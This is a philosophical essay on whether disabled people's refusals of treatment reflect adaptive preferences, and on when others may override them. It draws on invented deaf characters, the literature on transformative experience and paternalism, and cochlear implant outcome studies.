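Barnes also thinks that dismissing disabled people's testimony often wrongs them. She borrows the idea of *testimonial injustice* from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who says it occurs "when prejudice causes a hearer to give a deflated level of credibility" to what someone says. One of Fricker's examples is a police officer who doesn't believe a man because the man is black. Besides any practical harm he does, the officer wrongs the man specifically as someone who knows things and can tell them to others.

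Disbelief is unjust in this sense only when prejudice causes it. Paula's doctor does her an injustice if he doubts her account of her school because he thinks deaf people are always imagining slights, but not if she repeats the claim about balance and he doubts it because the trial results contradict it. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes says that diagnosing adaptive preference is unjustified in *most* cases where disabled people speak well of being disabled, so the diagnosis could still be justified in a particular case.

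One check for prejudice is to ask whether the doubter would apply the same standard to other large life changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests moving to another country, changing marital status and having a child. A woman who emigrated ten years ago has probably changed her goals and the people she compares herself with, but few would conclude that she can't tell whether her life is going well. She has also learned the language, and disabled people likewise adapt partly by learning new skills, which improve their lives in ways other people can observe.

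Much of what disabled people report can also be checked. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who at 42 was mostly paralysed and ate food from a blender. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home and showed artwork that she made by mouth or computer. A reader can accept these facts without trusting anyone's report of her feelings.

Marsh, who is sympathetic to Barnes, still thinks that testimony supports some claims much better than others. He imagines a deaf woman, Anita, who says she is happy and values being deaf. She is in a far better position to know this than a stranger who assumes her life is a nightmare. But if Anita adds that, prejudice aside, she would have been no better off as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she never had. Marsh, a philosopher in Minnesota, feels sure he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia, but admits he probably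 doesn't know this.

A still bolder claim is that disabled people in general are no worse off than others. Marsh thinks one person's testimony counts least for this claim, because disabled people disagree about it. Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily, writes that whatever good has come of her disorder, "the disorder itself is not good." In a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, 58% said they would not want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. Marsh complains that Barnes spends almost no time on such testimony.

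His distinction is persuasive, but it gives little reason to doubt that Ruth's refusal expresses her values. To tell whether it does, her assistant has to know what she cares about, and she is an excellent source on that. Her word does much less to settle whether she would be better off with the therapy.

Marsh wants people to trust disabled speakers more than they do, for two reasons that don't depend on injustice. First, if ordinary psychological processes can make a large part of humanity wrong about how well their lives are going, the same processes are at work in the sceptic, who should then doubt her own contentment too. Second, disbelief risks causing pain and showing disrespect if it is misplaced. The first reason seems better because it calls for more than politeness. A listener who worries only about giving offence may agree with things she has good reason to doubt.

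### Hearing people haven't tried the alternative either

By Terlazzo's test, a hearing woman's preference for hearing is no more secure than Ruth's preference for living without it. Ruth's indifference to sound looks suspicious because she has never been able to hear, but hardly any hearing person has lived as a Deaf person either. A hearing woman who says she would hate to be deaf grew up among people who talk, and has probably never thought of a Deaf life as one she might lead.

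Marsh finds the same weakness in hearing people's testimony. When a hearing man says he would have been less happy if he had been born deaf, Deaf people may fairly wonder how he knows. Marsh compares him to people who are certain that winning the lottery would make them far happier for life.

An adviser who discounts Ruth's preference because she hasn't tried the alternative should also discount his own. This doesn't show that deafness is as good as hearing. People who lost their hearing as adults have experienced both, so their testimony deserves more weight, though even they may find it hard to separate being deaf from the hardship of becoming deaf.

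A lack of options can also lead a patient to accept treatment. Suppose Ruth's school closed and no other employer in her town would pay for an interpreter. She might then ask for the therapy, though she cared no more about sound than before. Another patient might agree to an implant because his parents have pressed him for years, or because, as the National Association of the Deaf complains, he has heard only the medical side. If a clinic looks for pressure and false beliefs only in patients who refuse, it will find them only there, and its staff may conclude that only refusals go wrong. The clinic should question acceptances at least as carefully, since a patient can often choose an operation later but often can't undo one.

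### When every option costs something

Someone could remove pressure or false beliefs, but Hirji (2021), in *Oppressive Double Binds*, describes choices that stay bad however well the chooser understands them. Her first example is a junior professor who is the only woman and the only person of colour in her philosophy department. Students from underrepresented groups keep coming to her for support. If she gives it, her research suffers, and she may confirm the impression that people like her don't succeed in philosophy. If she turns them away, some may leave, and the profession stays as it is.

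Hirji calls this a *double bind*. A member of an oppressed group has to choose between going along with an oppressive norm and resisting it, and either choice helps to some degree to keep the oppression in place. Ordinary hard choices don't have this structure. A white male politician who defends asylum seekers may lose an election, so he has to weigh his career against his cause. But his defeat isn't in itself a setback for people like him, whereas the professor's failure would be a setback for people like her.

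Hirji takes the idea from the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compared oppression to a birdcage. Someone who looks at one wire at a time can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it. Similarly, each option in a double bind may look tolerable until one sees how it connects with the others.

Hirji's examples are mostly about careers, dress and sex, but the same structure seems to fit some choices about implants. A deaf office worker who gets an implant may find meetings easier. Her employer may then decide that deaf staff can adapt to the office and stop booking interpreters, which she still needs on bad days. If she declines the implant, she may miss promotions, and her colleagues may take this as proof that deafness holds people back. Missing promotions would also leave her with less money and influence to argue for interpreters.

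The office worker could be fully informed, perfectly rational and true to her own values, and still be in a double bind. Hirji therefore resists saying that people in double binds lack autonomy. Their problem is that they can't pursue a goal without partly undermining it, and more information or careful thought won't change that. An adviser who checked only for ignorance and confusion would find nothing wrong with the office worker's choice.

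Biopolitical Philosophy's *Hirji and the Naturalization of Oppression* (2022) objects that Hirji's article relies on a division between natural and political facts, and that philosophers have traditionally classed disability as natural. The objection matters here because if all the disadvantages of deafness were natural, the office worker would face a hard choice but not a double bind. But some clearly aren't natural, since her employer decides whether to book interpreters.

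One practical lesson is to be slow to blame. *Prospects for a Progressive Critique of Self-Sexualizing Rap Music* uses Hirji's analysis to explain why arguments about Black women rappers who sexualise themselves reach a stalemate. Some critics call the rappers agents of their own oppression, while others praise them as empowering. Similarly, a deaf person may be told that she has deserted her community if she gets an implant, or that her deafness is now her own choice if she doesn't.

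The idea doesn't cover every decision that involves a loss. Paula's hearing colleagues have no paid leave either, so her lost wages are simply a money problem. Ruth is barely in a bind, because everyone at her school signs and she loses little there by refusing.

### Four questions for both women

The accounts of adaptive preference disagree about what makes a preference suspect, but between them they suggest four things to ask about a refusal:

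1. Which belief does it depend on?
2. Would it survive better options?
3. Has she met people who chose otherwise?
4. Does she endorse how she came to hold it?

Ruth's refusal depends mainly on her belief that she would spend months learning to make sense of sound, and that she has better uses for the time. The first part is well supported, and the second is a judgement about her own life. Paula's refusal depends partly on the claim about balance, which someone can correct. It matters who does, because the video was in sign language and the clinic's leaflet wasn't. That also makes Paula's belief in the video less foolish than it sounds.

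**Better options.** This question comes from Khader. Paid leave and a clinic in the next street would make no difference to Ruth but might make a great deal of difference to Paula. An adviser could easily miss this, because each of Paula's reasons may be enough by itself. If he only corrects the claim about balance, she will still refuse because of the wages, and if he only finds her the wages, she will still refuse because of her balance. After trying each separately, he might conclude that neither matters and that she doesn't want to hear. He needs to ask what she would do if all the obstacles were gone at once.

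Even then, her answer is a guess about a situation she has never been in, and people guess badly about such situations. A decision she made after getting the leave and the facts would be better evidence.

**Other people's choices.** Two of Ruth's colleagues have implants; one loves hers and the other keeps his in a drawer. The only implant users Paula knows are school friends who had no say, so she has never met anyone who chose to hear as an adult and was glad of it. So few adults have had the gene therapy itself that almost nobody could pass this test for it yet, and implant users are the nearest substitute.

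Begon argues that someone has voluntarily turned down an option only if it was a live one, meaning that she could see herself as the kind of person who takes it. Meeting people who have taken the option can make it live, which a leaflet rarely does. A deaf man who is about to accept an implant and has never met a contented Deaf adult may likewise be unable to see himself as someone who declines it.

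Begon gives the example of a woman who gave up her dream of being a scientist because a sexist teacher kept undermining her. If she learns that this is why she gave it up and is appalled, she has reason to reconsider. If she learns this but has since come to see more value in philosophy, she now has a separate reason for her preference. Ruth's case is like the second. When her assistant suggests that she lost interest in sound because she could never have it, she says that this is probably true, and that she still doesn't want to spend a year on it. Paula thinks she was right to distrust the surgeon who visited her school. It is less clear whether she would extend that distrust to every surgeon once she thought about it.

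A person's endorsement of her preference doesn't prove that her refusal is based on her values, however. Begon's would-be scientist might say that the teacher was right, much as Friedman's obedient wife might approve of her upbringing. Someone may also learn where a preference came from and then dismiss what she learned, insisting that she never wanted to go to university anyway.

Barnes proposes looking instead for signs of a clash between the preference and the rest of the person's life, such as fear or anxiety. This works for a woman who says she wants to stay with a violent husband but is frightened of him. Begon replies that people who have absorbed milder forms of oppression may feel no distress, and that many good choices cause anxiety. She is right that such a clash can't serve as a definition, but an adviser would still learn something from noticing that Paula became frightened whenever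 surgery came up.

Together, the answers suggest that Ruth refuses because of her values. Paula's circumstances explain most of her refusal, although she might also not want to hear. The questions don't produce a score, and two careful advisers could disagree about a case that falls between Ruth's and Paula's.

### Why better options come first

Paula's refusal may be reasonable. If three weeks without pay would put her behind on the rent, staying at work is sensible. Some wariness of surgeons is also sensible, given the only one she has known. Begon describes a disabled person who reasonably decides against university because the ones available are exclusionary, though she would prefer an accessible one. Only her *choice* has adapted to her options, not her preference. The same would be true of Jayamma if she had wanted a promotion but saw no point in asking.

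When only the choice has adapted, Begon thinks a government should ask the people concerned what the missing alternatives should be and then supply them, but shouldn't interfere with the choice just because it is adaptive. This seems right in Paula's case. Her problem is that she has too few acceptable options, and pushing her into surgery would remove one of them. She would still lose the wages and would have a new reason to distrust surgeons.

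Better options should include better ways of staying deaf. If Paula's employer offered paid leave for the therapy but still refused to hire an interpreter for staff meetings, she might accept for the same sort of reason she now refuses, a lack of options. We would learn more about what she wants from her decision if she could have either the leave or the interpreter.

New options aren't always enough, because a person who has come to believe that an opportunity is "not for people like me" may ignore it when it arrives. Begon recommends discussion that helps her see why the option might be valuable and that she could take it up. This is reasonable but easy to abuse. An adviser could treat every refusal that persists after a person's options improve as a sign of some deeper distortion, and so accept no answer except yes. If Paula has the leave, the facts and a few frank conversations with people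 who chose differently, and she still says no, the adviser should believe her.

*Supported decision-making* is a practical way to give this kind of help. The person gets help with whatever she finds difficult about a decision, but she still makes it herself. Its advocates developed it mainly for people with intellectual or cognitive disabilities, whose decisions courts and families have often made for them. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that disabled people should "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others." The help may be as simple as written reminders for someone with a poor memory, or it may be a structured conversation in which a supporter helps someone work out which of her values bear on the decision. Advocates add that deciding is a skill, so people whose relatives always decide for them get little chance to improve at it.

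Paula can decide for herself and doesn't need anyone to protect her legal right to do so. But few people make medical decisions alone, and she could use the kinds of help that others get. An interpreter could go through the leaflet with her. Someone who reads trial reports could check the video's claim, and a Deaf adult who chose an implant could tell her what the first year was like. A supporter could ask what she would want if money were no concern, and give her a few weeks to think about it.

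The main danger is that a supporter may steer Paula without meaning to, by choosing which facts to explain or whom she meets. She could reduce this risk by picking her own supporters, including at least one who thinks she should accept and one who thinks she should refuse.

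## Can anyone know in advance that a refusal is a mistake?

People sometimes regret choices that were entirely their own, so an adviser who accepts that Paula's refusal is hers may still believe she would be glad to have had the therapy. It is hard to see how he could know this beforehand, partly because the therapy might change the person whose opinion he is trying to predict.

### Choosing a life one can't imagine

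The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the best-known account of such choices in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what a thing is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of the durian, a fruit whose smell people compare to dead rats. No description can tell a newcomer whether she will love it. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what a person cares about most. Eating a durian presumably doesn't do that, but Paul thinks having a first child changes a parent in both ways. She reserves the term *transformative experience* for experiences that do both.

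Her examples in *Whose Preferences?* (2020) include fighting in a war, religious conversion and getting a cochlear implant. Some philosophers think she exaggerates how little people can know beforehand. A woman who has brought up a much younger brother, for instance, has a fair idea of what parenthood is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that this reply is weakest when someone gains a new sense. Ruth can feel a drum through the floor, but she has never experienced anything much like hearing a voice.

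This matters because the usual theory of rational choice requires her to put a value on each outcome. Suppose Ruth thought she had an even chance of following speech, worth 10 to her, or of hearing only noise, worth −4. The expected value of the therapy would be half of 10 plus half of −4, or 3, which is more than the 0 she gets by staying as she is. A large enough trial could supply the probabilities. But the 10 and the −4 depend on what hearing would be like for her, and she can't find that out beforehand. The therapy might also change her values, and then she would no longer agree with the numbers she had chosen.

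Paul doubts that any deeper preference, shared by a person's earlier and later selves, can settle a conflict of this kind. She discusses Mrs Black, who asks her doctors not to prolong her life if she ever stops recognising her family. Mrs Black later develops dementia and no longer recognises them, but she is happy and wants treatment.

The argument also applies to Ruth, because if she can't put a value on hearing, she can't know that it would be worse than what she has. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Ruth doesn't want to, so on this approach she can rationally refuse. A weakness of the approach is that it ignores how the choice affects other people, such as her husband. But most of Ruth's reasons don't depend on what sound is like. She knows what her present life is worth to her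 and roughly how long the training would take. The adviser's claim that she would be better off hearing depends more on the value of hearing than her refusal does.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions before Paul did, recommended taking them in small, reversible steps. Ruth could try an implant in one ear, leave it switched off if she hated it, and keep the other ear eligible for the therapy. She would still need an operation, though, and an implant doesn't sound like natural hearing.

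### Asking people who have done it

Ruth can at least ask people who have gained hearing. In a reply to Paul described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe. It would clearly be rational to look, so a person can know that an experience is worth having without knowing what it is like.

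This is right about the box, but people who gain hearing don't all give the same report. Finlay and Molano-Fisher (2008), in *'Transforming' self and world*, describe Pat, who received an implant after 50 years of profound deafness. She lost her comfortable world and found herself in one full of "hyper-noise". Her relationships changed, including the one with herself, and she found the new world a mixed blessing. Looking into the box leaves people's values as they were.

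Paul accepts part of the reply. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), an exchange with the psychologist Paul Bloom and a statistically minded blogger, she agrees that when good data contradict someone's sense of what she will enjoy, the rational thing is to follow the data. She still worries about how to interpret the data. If most people like Ruth report being happy after the change, Ruth still has to ask whether she would be happier or would "just be a different person".

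It can also be unclear who counts as being like Ruth. Sarah Moss illustrates this with childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her own chance is a half. Ruth's adviser has the same difficulty. *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients* followed up 34 adults who had been deaf since before they learned to speak. A year after getting an implant, their scores on a word-recognition test ranged from 0% to 100%. About 44% of them did well, with an average score of 65%. Before telling Ruth that she had a 44% chance of doing well, the adviser would need to know that nothing about her, such as a life spent signing, made her more like the people who did badly.

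Richard Pettigrew goes further and proposes collecting evidence about how people's values change as well as how their lives turn out. He then combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. In a simplified case, Ruth now rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and a hearing life at 4. If she declines, she will go on rating her life at 7. If she accepts, she will come to rate her hearing life at 8. If her present values have weight *w* and her later values have weight 1 − *w*, declining scores 7 whatever *w* is. Accepting scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), which is 8 − 4*w*, so it scores higher than declining only if *w* is less than a quarter.

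No trial can measure *w*. An adviser who looks only at how satisfied patients are afterwards has in effect set it at zero, and he needs to justify that. Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats Ruth's future self as a third party, and that it may be impossible to put the two selves' ratings on one scale. Pettigrew has proposed a way to do this, but it is an open question whether it works. The reply from testimony does show that, with enough good data, the adviser could predict how Ruth would rate her life after the therapy, but he would still have to show why that rating should override the one she gives now.

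### "You'll be glad you did it"

People often try to talk someone out of a refusal by telling them that they will be glad later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where such reasoning works. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

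She then imagines parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. They have Deaf friends who value their lives and don't wish their deafness had been treated when they were babies. The parents expect that Stevie would grow up to feel the same, and that they would love the man he became and not want him to be utterly different. So if they refuse the implant, they will be glad they did, but it doesn't seem to follow that they should refuse.

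One problem is that if Stevie had the implant, his parents would love the hearing man he became and be glad about that too, so the same reasoning would support both choices. Harman thinks this is only part of what goes wrong, because people who would be glad either way tend to conclude that either choice is reasonable, which is sometimes false. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will love the child and be glad it exists. If she waits, she will be equally glad of a child she has in her twenties, but it would still be unreasonable for her to get pregnant at fourteen.

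Harman traces the error to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*, under which someone should prefer a thing now if she can foresee reasonably preferring it later, when she will be no worse informed and no worse a judge. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change in the meantime. But preferences can also depend on whom we love. Stevie's parents will love a particular man whose character was partly shaped by deafness, and they can reasonably prefer him as he is even if another life would have been better for him. When the surgeon asks for their decision, they don't yet love that man, so they can't use this reason. In the case of Harman's paper, by contrast, she would be glad because finishing it was the better choice.

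Harman also thinks that the parents should choose the implant, because the losses of deafness outweigh its benefits. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doesn't share that view but agrees that the parents' reasoning is bad. Her more disturbing example is an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father could perhaps have predicted this gratitude, but it wouldn't have justified what he did. Howard thinks his mistake was to consider only one future. People's later attitudes can help justify a decision made for them, but only if one compares the attitudes they would have in all the relevant futures. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the idea of breaking them would presumably have horrified the son.

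For the same reasons, an adviser who tells Ruth that she will be glad of the therapy hasn't shown that it would be better for her. She might be glad because hearing had improved her life or because she had become attached to the person she now was, and he can't easily tell which. Ruth's contentment with being deaf doesn't prove that she is right either, since she might have been just as content as a hearing person.

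Ruth differs from Stevie's parents in that she already loves the life that deafness has shaped, so her attachment to it can be a reason to refuse now. If people can reasonably prefer a life they love to a better one, the adviser could show that Ruth would be better off hearing without showing that she should accept. This stretches Harman's argument, which is about preferences concerning the past. One could also object that Ruth would keep her husband and probably her job either way. But it would be odd if her attachment could justify being glad tomorrow that she refused, yet had no bearing on whether to refuse today.

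### How many people stop using their implants

Researchers who follow up with implant users mostly ask whether they still wear the device and how satisfied they are. Neither answer quite measures regret. Someone may stop wearing the device and still be glad she tried it, or wear it every day and wish she had never had the operation.

*Cochlear implantation outcomes in adults*, a review of recent research, found 20 articles that reported on implant use, covering 992 people. Only 30 of them (3%) had stopped using their implants, but 16 of those 30 had lost their hearing before they learned to speak, as Ruth did. The implication for her depends on how many of the 992 had the same history. If a tenth did, about 16% of people with that history had stopped, and if half did, about 3% had.

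*Personalizing Cochlear Implant Care in Single-Sided Deafness* cites research on children deaf in both ears, in which 6.8% were not using their implants after five years and 12.3% after ten. At other follow-up points, the share was between about 1% and 3%. According to *Time course from cochlear implant surgery to non-use for congenitally deaf recipients*, children are more likely to stop using their implants or use them less if they were older at the operation, had complications or faced peer pressure. Parents usually made the original decision, so a teenager who takes the device off may be making her first real choice about it.

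*Functional Outcomes and Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation* reports that people who became deaf early and got an implant late are consistently satisfied, even when their hearing barely improves. Two of the studies it cites found no significant correlation between how much people's hearing improved and how much benefit they reported. Perhaps these users value hearing a doorbell or a child's laugh more than scoring well on a word test. But if we suspect that Deaf people have talked themselves into being content, we should suspect the same of patients who went through surgery and months of training for almost no measurable gain.

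The samples also leave people out. *Satisfaction and quality of life in cochlear implant users* (Ledesma, Evangelista and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 users with long periods of deafness at one private clinic. Such a survey can easily miss people who have given up on the device and stopped coming. *Is the cochlear implant a successful long-term solution* shows how they can drop out of the results. The researchers identified 41 people who had received an implant for deafness in one ear, and interviewed 38 of them six to eleven years after they began using it. Four had stopped using it, which the researchers reported as 9.8% (4 of 41). If the three who weren't interviewed had also stopped, the figure would be 17%. The four who had stopped all refused further testing, so the test results came entirely from people who still used the implant.

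Nobody in these studies refused an implant, which is their largest gap for Ruth's purposes. Clinics choose patients they expect to benefit, and adults who agree to surgery presumably care more about hearing than those who decline. Even if 97% of people who accept an implant keep using it, we can't conclude that 97% of those who refuse would have done the same. It would be useful to follow refusers for years and ask whether they regret it. Even then, researchers wouldn't know whether a contented refuser would have been happier with the implant, or whether a regretful one would have been disappointed by it.

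### Better memory and longer life

The arguments so far have been about gaining a sense that most people have, but some refusals concern improvements beyond ordinary health. Omar, another invented character, is a history teacher with an average memory. He declines a safe drug that would permanently improve it by a fifth, saying his memory is fine as it is.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would suspect him of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for how things already are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they discuss an experiment in which some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and all could then swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had. If only their tastes had mattered, the percentage who kept the mug and the percentage who kept the chocolate should have added up to roughly 100, but they added up to about 180.

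Their *reversal test* starts with the question of whether Omar would like his memory to be a fifth worse. He wouldn't, so he believes that a change in either direction would be bad. If he is right, his present memory is at or near the best possible level, which would be a remarkable coincidence, since he owes it to genes and luck. The test doesn't prove him wrong, but he now has to explain why his present level is best, and if he can't, other people have some reason to suspect bias. He may have a good explanation, such as that remembering every insult would make him miserable.

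Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double reversal test*. They illustrate it with intelligence, but it works equally well for memory. Suppose a pollutant that nobody can remove gets into the water and begins to damage Omar's memory. He takes the drug, which exactly cancels the damage. Years later the pollutant disappears, but the drug's effect is permanent, so his memory is about to become a fifth better than it ever was. A second pill would keep it at its old level. If Omar wouldn't take that pill, he is willing to live with the better memory he originally turned down, so it looks as though he was objecting to change itself.

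Omar might answer that getting used to a better memory is a nuisance. This appeals to transition costs, which also came up in the argument about causing disability. But he would face much the same nuisance once the pollutant had gone. If he wouldn't think it worth taking a pill to avoid the nuisance then, it can hardly be his main reason for refusing now.

He has a stronger argument if he appeals to risk. The test accounts for any danger in *having* a better memory, because he would face that danger in both situations, but not for the danger of taking a new drug. In the story he had a strong reason to run that risk, and by the end he has already taken the drug safely. He could therefore refuse the drug today and refuse the second pill later without being biased. He might also refuse the second pill because he dislikes the idea of damaging a healthy brain, whatever he thinks of the result.

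Or Omar may be attached to who he is. He may like being a vague man who rediscovers his favourite books every few years. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can have reason to keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something somewhat better, and this seems to apply to a person's character. If this is Omar's real reason, he should be willing to take the second pill. If he is, his answers are consistent, and an outsider who still calls him biased has to show that the attachment itself is irrational.

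The simple version of the test doesn't work for Ruth, because she has almost no hearing to lose. We can adapt the double version by supposing that she is about to gain hearing without treatment, and that a harmless pill would prevent it. If she would take the pill, her refusal isn't just inertia. She might well take it, because without it she would still have to spend months learning what the noises meant.

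People who decline a longer life face the test too. Someone who turns down thirty extra healthy years would probably hate to die thirty years early, so she needs to explain why the usual span is about right. Bernard Williams offered one explanation in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay about a woman in a play who has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and refuses another dose. Williams argued that if her character stays the same, she will eventually run out of things that interest her, and if it changes enough to prevent that, the later life may have too little to do with anything she wants now. He was writing about living forever, so his argument is much weaker against an extra thirty years, but his point about a changed character is close to Paul's.

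### Mastery and the true self

Michael Sandel's objection to enhancement doesn't depend on whether Omar would be better off. In *The Case against Perfection*, a 2004 essay he later expanded into a book, he argues that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery, a wish to remake human nature to suit our purposes. People with this attitude stop seeing their talents, and their children's, as unearned gifts, and he expects them to feel less solidarity with the less fortunate. The book opens with a Deaf couple who sought a sperm donor from a family with generations of deafness so that their child would be deaf. Sandel's worry about designing children applies whether the parents want deafness or high test scores.

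Frances Kamm replied that someone can want an enhancement for the good it does without wanting mastery for its own sake. Omar might simply like to remember his pupils' names. She added that even a bad attitude in the person acting doesn't make an act wrong. These are strong replies to the claim that Omar *shouldn't* take the drug. But he could accept both and still refuse because he values being grateful for what he was given. An outsider who showed him how much the drug would improve his life wouldn't have addressed that reason. (Sandel has no quarrel with healing, so whether his objection covers Ruth's therapy depends on whether she has anything to heal.)

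Other people refuse because they think the improved person wouldn't really be them. Much of this debate began with the antidepressant Prozac. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient, Tess, who became confident and sociable on the drug. When she came off it, she complained that she was no longer herself. Carl Elliott wrote that even if Prozac gave him a better personality, this would be troubling because the personality wouldn't be his. He also imagined a suburban accountant who feels his life is empty. A drug might remove the feeling, but the accountant may be right about his life, and he would lose his reason to change it.

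David DeGrazia answered that Elliott's worry treats the self as something fixed that people can only discover or betray. We also create ourselves, by studying, having therapy or moving abroad. If a woman thinks carefully about who she wants to be and takes a drug as part of that project, DeGrazia sees no reason to call the result inauthentic. He seems right that a trait can come from outside and still be one's own, as Ruth's sign language and Omar's knowledge of history did. But he relies on the values a person has when she chooses, which give less guidance when a treatment may change them unpredictably. Tess's approval of her new self doesn't settle the matter, for the reasons Harman gives.

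DeGrazia and Elliott disagree much less about refusals. On DeGrazia's account, Omar shapes himself by declining the drug just as he would by taking it. On Elliott's, he could turn down a personality he admits is better without making a mistake.

### Which mistakes an outsider can establish

An adviser can show in advance that someone has a fact wrong if the fact is already settled. He can show Paula the trial results on balance, but doctors have treated too few adults for him to show Ruth that she would learn to follow speech. If he calls her doubts a mistake, he is guessing. Even a proven error may not have affected the decision, as when Paula would have declined anyway because of her wages.

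The adviser can often establish that a refusal is a poor means to the person's own end. If Ruth plans to keep the therapy open and to have implants in both ears meanwhile, her plan defeats itself, and nobody needs to know what sound is like to see this. If Omar refuses the drug while longing to remember more, and has no objection to its risks or to what it would do to him, his refusal also works against his own goal. But the adviser has to know the person's goals and how she ranks them, because a refusal that frustrates one goal may serve another that she hasn't mentioned.

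A mistake about ends is much harder to establish. To show that Ruth is wrong not to want hearing, the adviser would have to know how she would experience it, justify the weight he gives to her later values, and rule out the possibility that she would be glad only because she had grown attached to her new life. He could instead appeal to a theory that music and voices improve a person's life whatever she thinks of them. Such a theory may be true, and Ruth may be missing something wonderful. But people who agree on all the facts about her still reject theories of that kind, so he would not have proved her mistaken. His case would be stronger if her present values and any she might come to have all favoured hearing. But then she would already have most reason to want it by her own standards, so her mistake would be about means.

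## When another person may override a refusal

Showing that a refusal is a mistake doesn't give anyone the right to overrule it. Philosophers who ask what would give someone that right often begin with an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that inspectors have found unsafe. Mill thinks an onlooker who has no time to warn him may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because being free means being able to do what one wants, and he doesn't want to fall into the water.

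Mill's next point matters more for medical refusals. If the bridge is only risky, nobody but the man can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. The onlooker should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Paula, the laundry worker who believes that the gene therapy often ruins people's balance, is in the reverse position, like someone who stays off a fairly sound bridge because of a rumour that it is rotten. By Mill's reasoning, someone should correct her belief, but nobody may force the therapy on her, because there is time to talk to her and it isn't certain that she would like the result. Stopping the man also leaves him free to cross ten minutes later, whereas a surgeon who treated Paula against her will couldn't give her back the choice.

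### Paternalism and its kinds

Interfering with people for their own good is *paternalism*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that one person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person interfering doesn't have her consent.
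3. He interferes only because he believes it will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. Dworkin is unsure, for instance, whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who might kill himself has limited his liberty. The second can hold even if the person never objects, because she may not know what is happening. The third excludes some very bad behaviour. If Paula's manager pressed her to have the therapy to avoid hiring an interpreter, he wouldn't be acting paternalistically, even if he told her it was for her own good.

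Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, defended *soft paternalism*, which permits interfering with a choice only when it isn't voluntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, lists what makes a choice less voluntary on his account: coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and a lack of careful thought. A soft paternalist may hold Mill's man while she checks whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, she must let go, even if he means to die. A *hard paternalist* thinks it is sometimes permissible to keep holding him even then.

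Dworkin separately distinguishes *weak* paternalism, which corrects only people's choice of means, from *strong* paternalism, which also corrects their ends. A weak paternalist would make a motorist wear a seat belt if the motorist prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he cares more about the wind in his hair than about safety. Ruth's plan to get implants in both ears while she waits for the therapy would defeat her own purpose, so a weak paternalist could in principle step in, though in practice he would only have to tell her that. Her lack of interest in sound is a matter of ends, so only a strong paternalist would claim a right to interfere with it.

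Critics say that soft paternalism allows both too much interference and too little. Few decisions meet all of Feinberg's conditions, so a soft paternalist could find grounds to interfere with many of them, even though some people like to decide on impulse. Yet once a choice is voluntary enough, soft paternalism sets no limit on the harm a person may do herself. Richard Arneson objects that this makes an enormous moral difference depend on whether a choice is barely voluntary enough or falls just short.

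His complaint is fair where someone is about to do something catastrophic, such as selling himself into slavery. Mill himself would not enforce that contract, because the man would be giving up the freedom that justifies letting him choose. The complaint has less force against Ruth's refusal, which is far from catastrophic and leaves her free to ask for the therapy next year.

### Substituting one's own judgement

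Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism need not restrict anyone's liberty. As Begon explains her account, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her judgement for someone else's about his interests or matters that are properly his to control, assuming that hers is better. Suppose a friend won't help you put up shelves because he thinks you ought to learn carpentry and won't learn without a push. He hasn't coerced you, and you had no right to his help, but he has still made a decision that was yours to make.

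People can act paternalistically even when they agree about what is good for the other person. A man who hides his wife's cigarettes after she has said she wants to quit trusts her judgement but not her willpower. Daniel Groll describes a doctor who operates before an unconscious patient wakes up, for fear that the patient would refuse. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed. Similarly, a sister who accepted the therapy on Ruth's behalf would wrong her even if Ruth had been about to accept it herself.

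Shiffrin's account of paternalism covers some cases that most philosophers would leave out. If a park ranger stops a climber only because an accident would devastate the climber's wife, Shiffrin calls this paternalism, although the ranger isn't acting for the climber's good. She also doesn't explain how to tell which matters are properly under a person's control.

Peter de Marneffe makes a more damaging objection. A speed limit substitutes the government's judgement for drivers', but few drivers feel insulted by it. Distrusting someone's judgement may imply only that she makes the kinds of mistake everyone makes. An audiologist who thinks he understands trial results better than Paula is probably right, and she needn't take offence.

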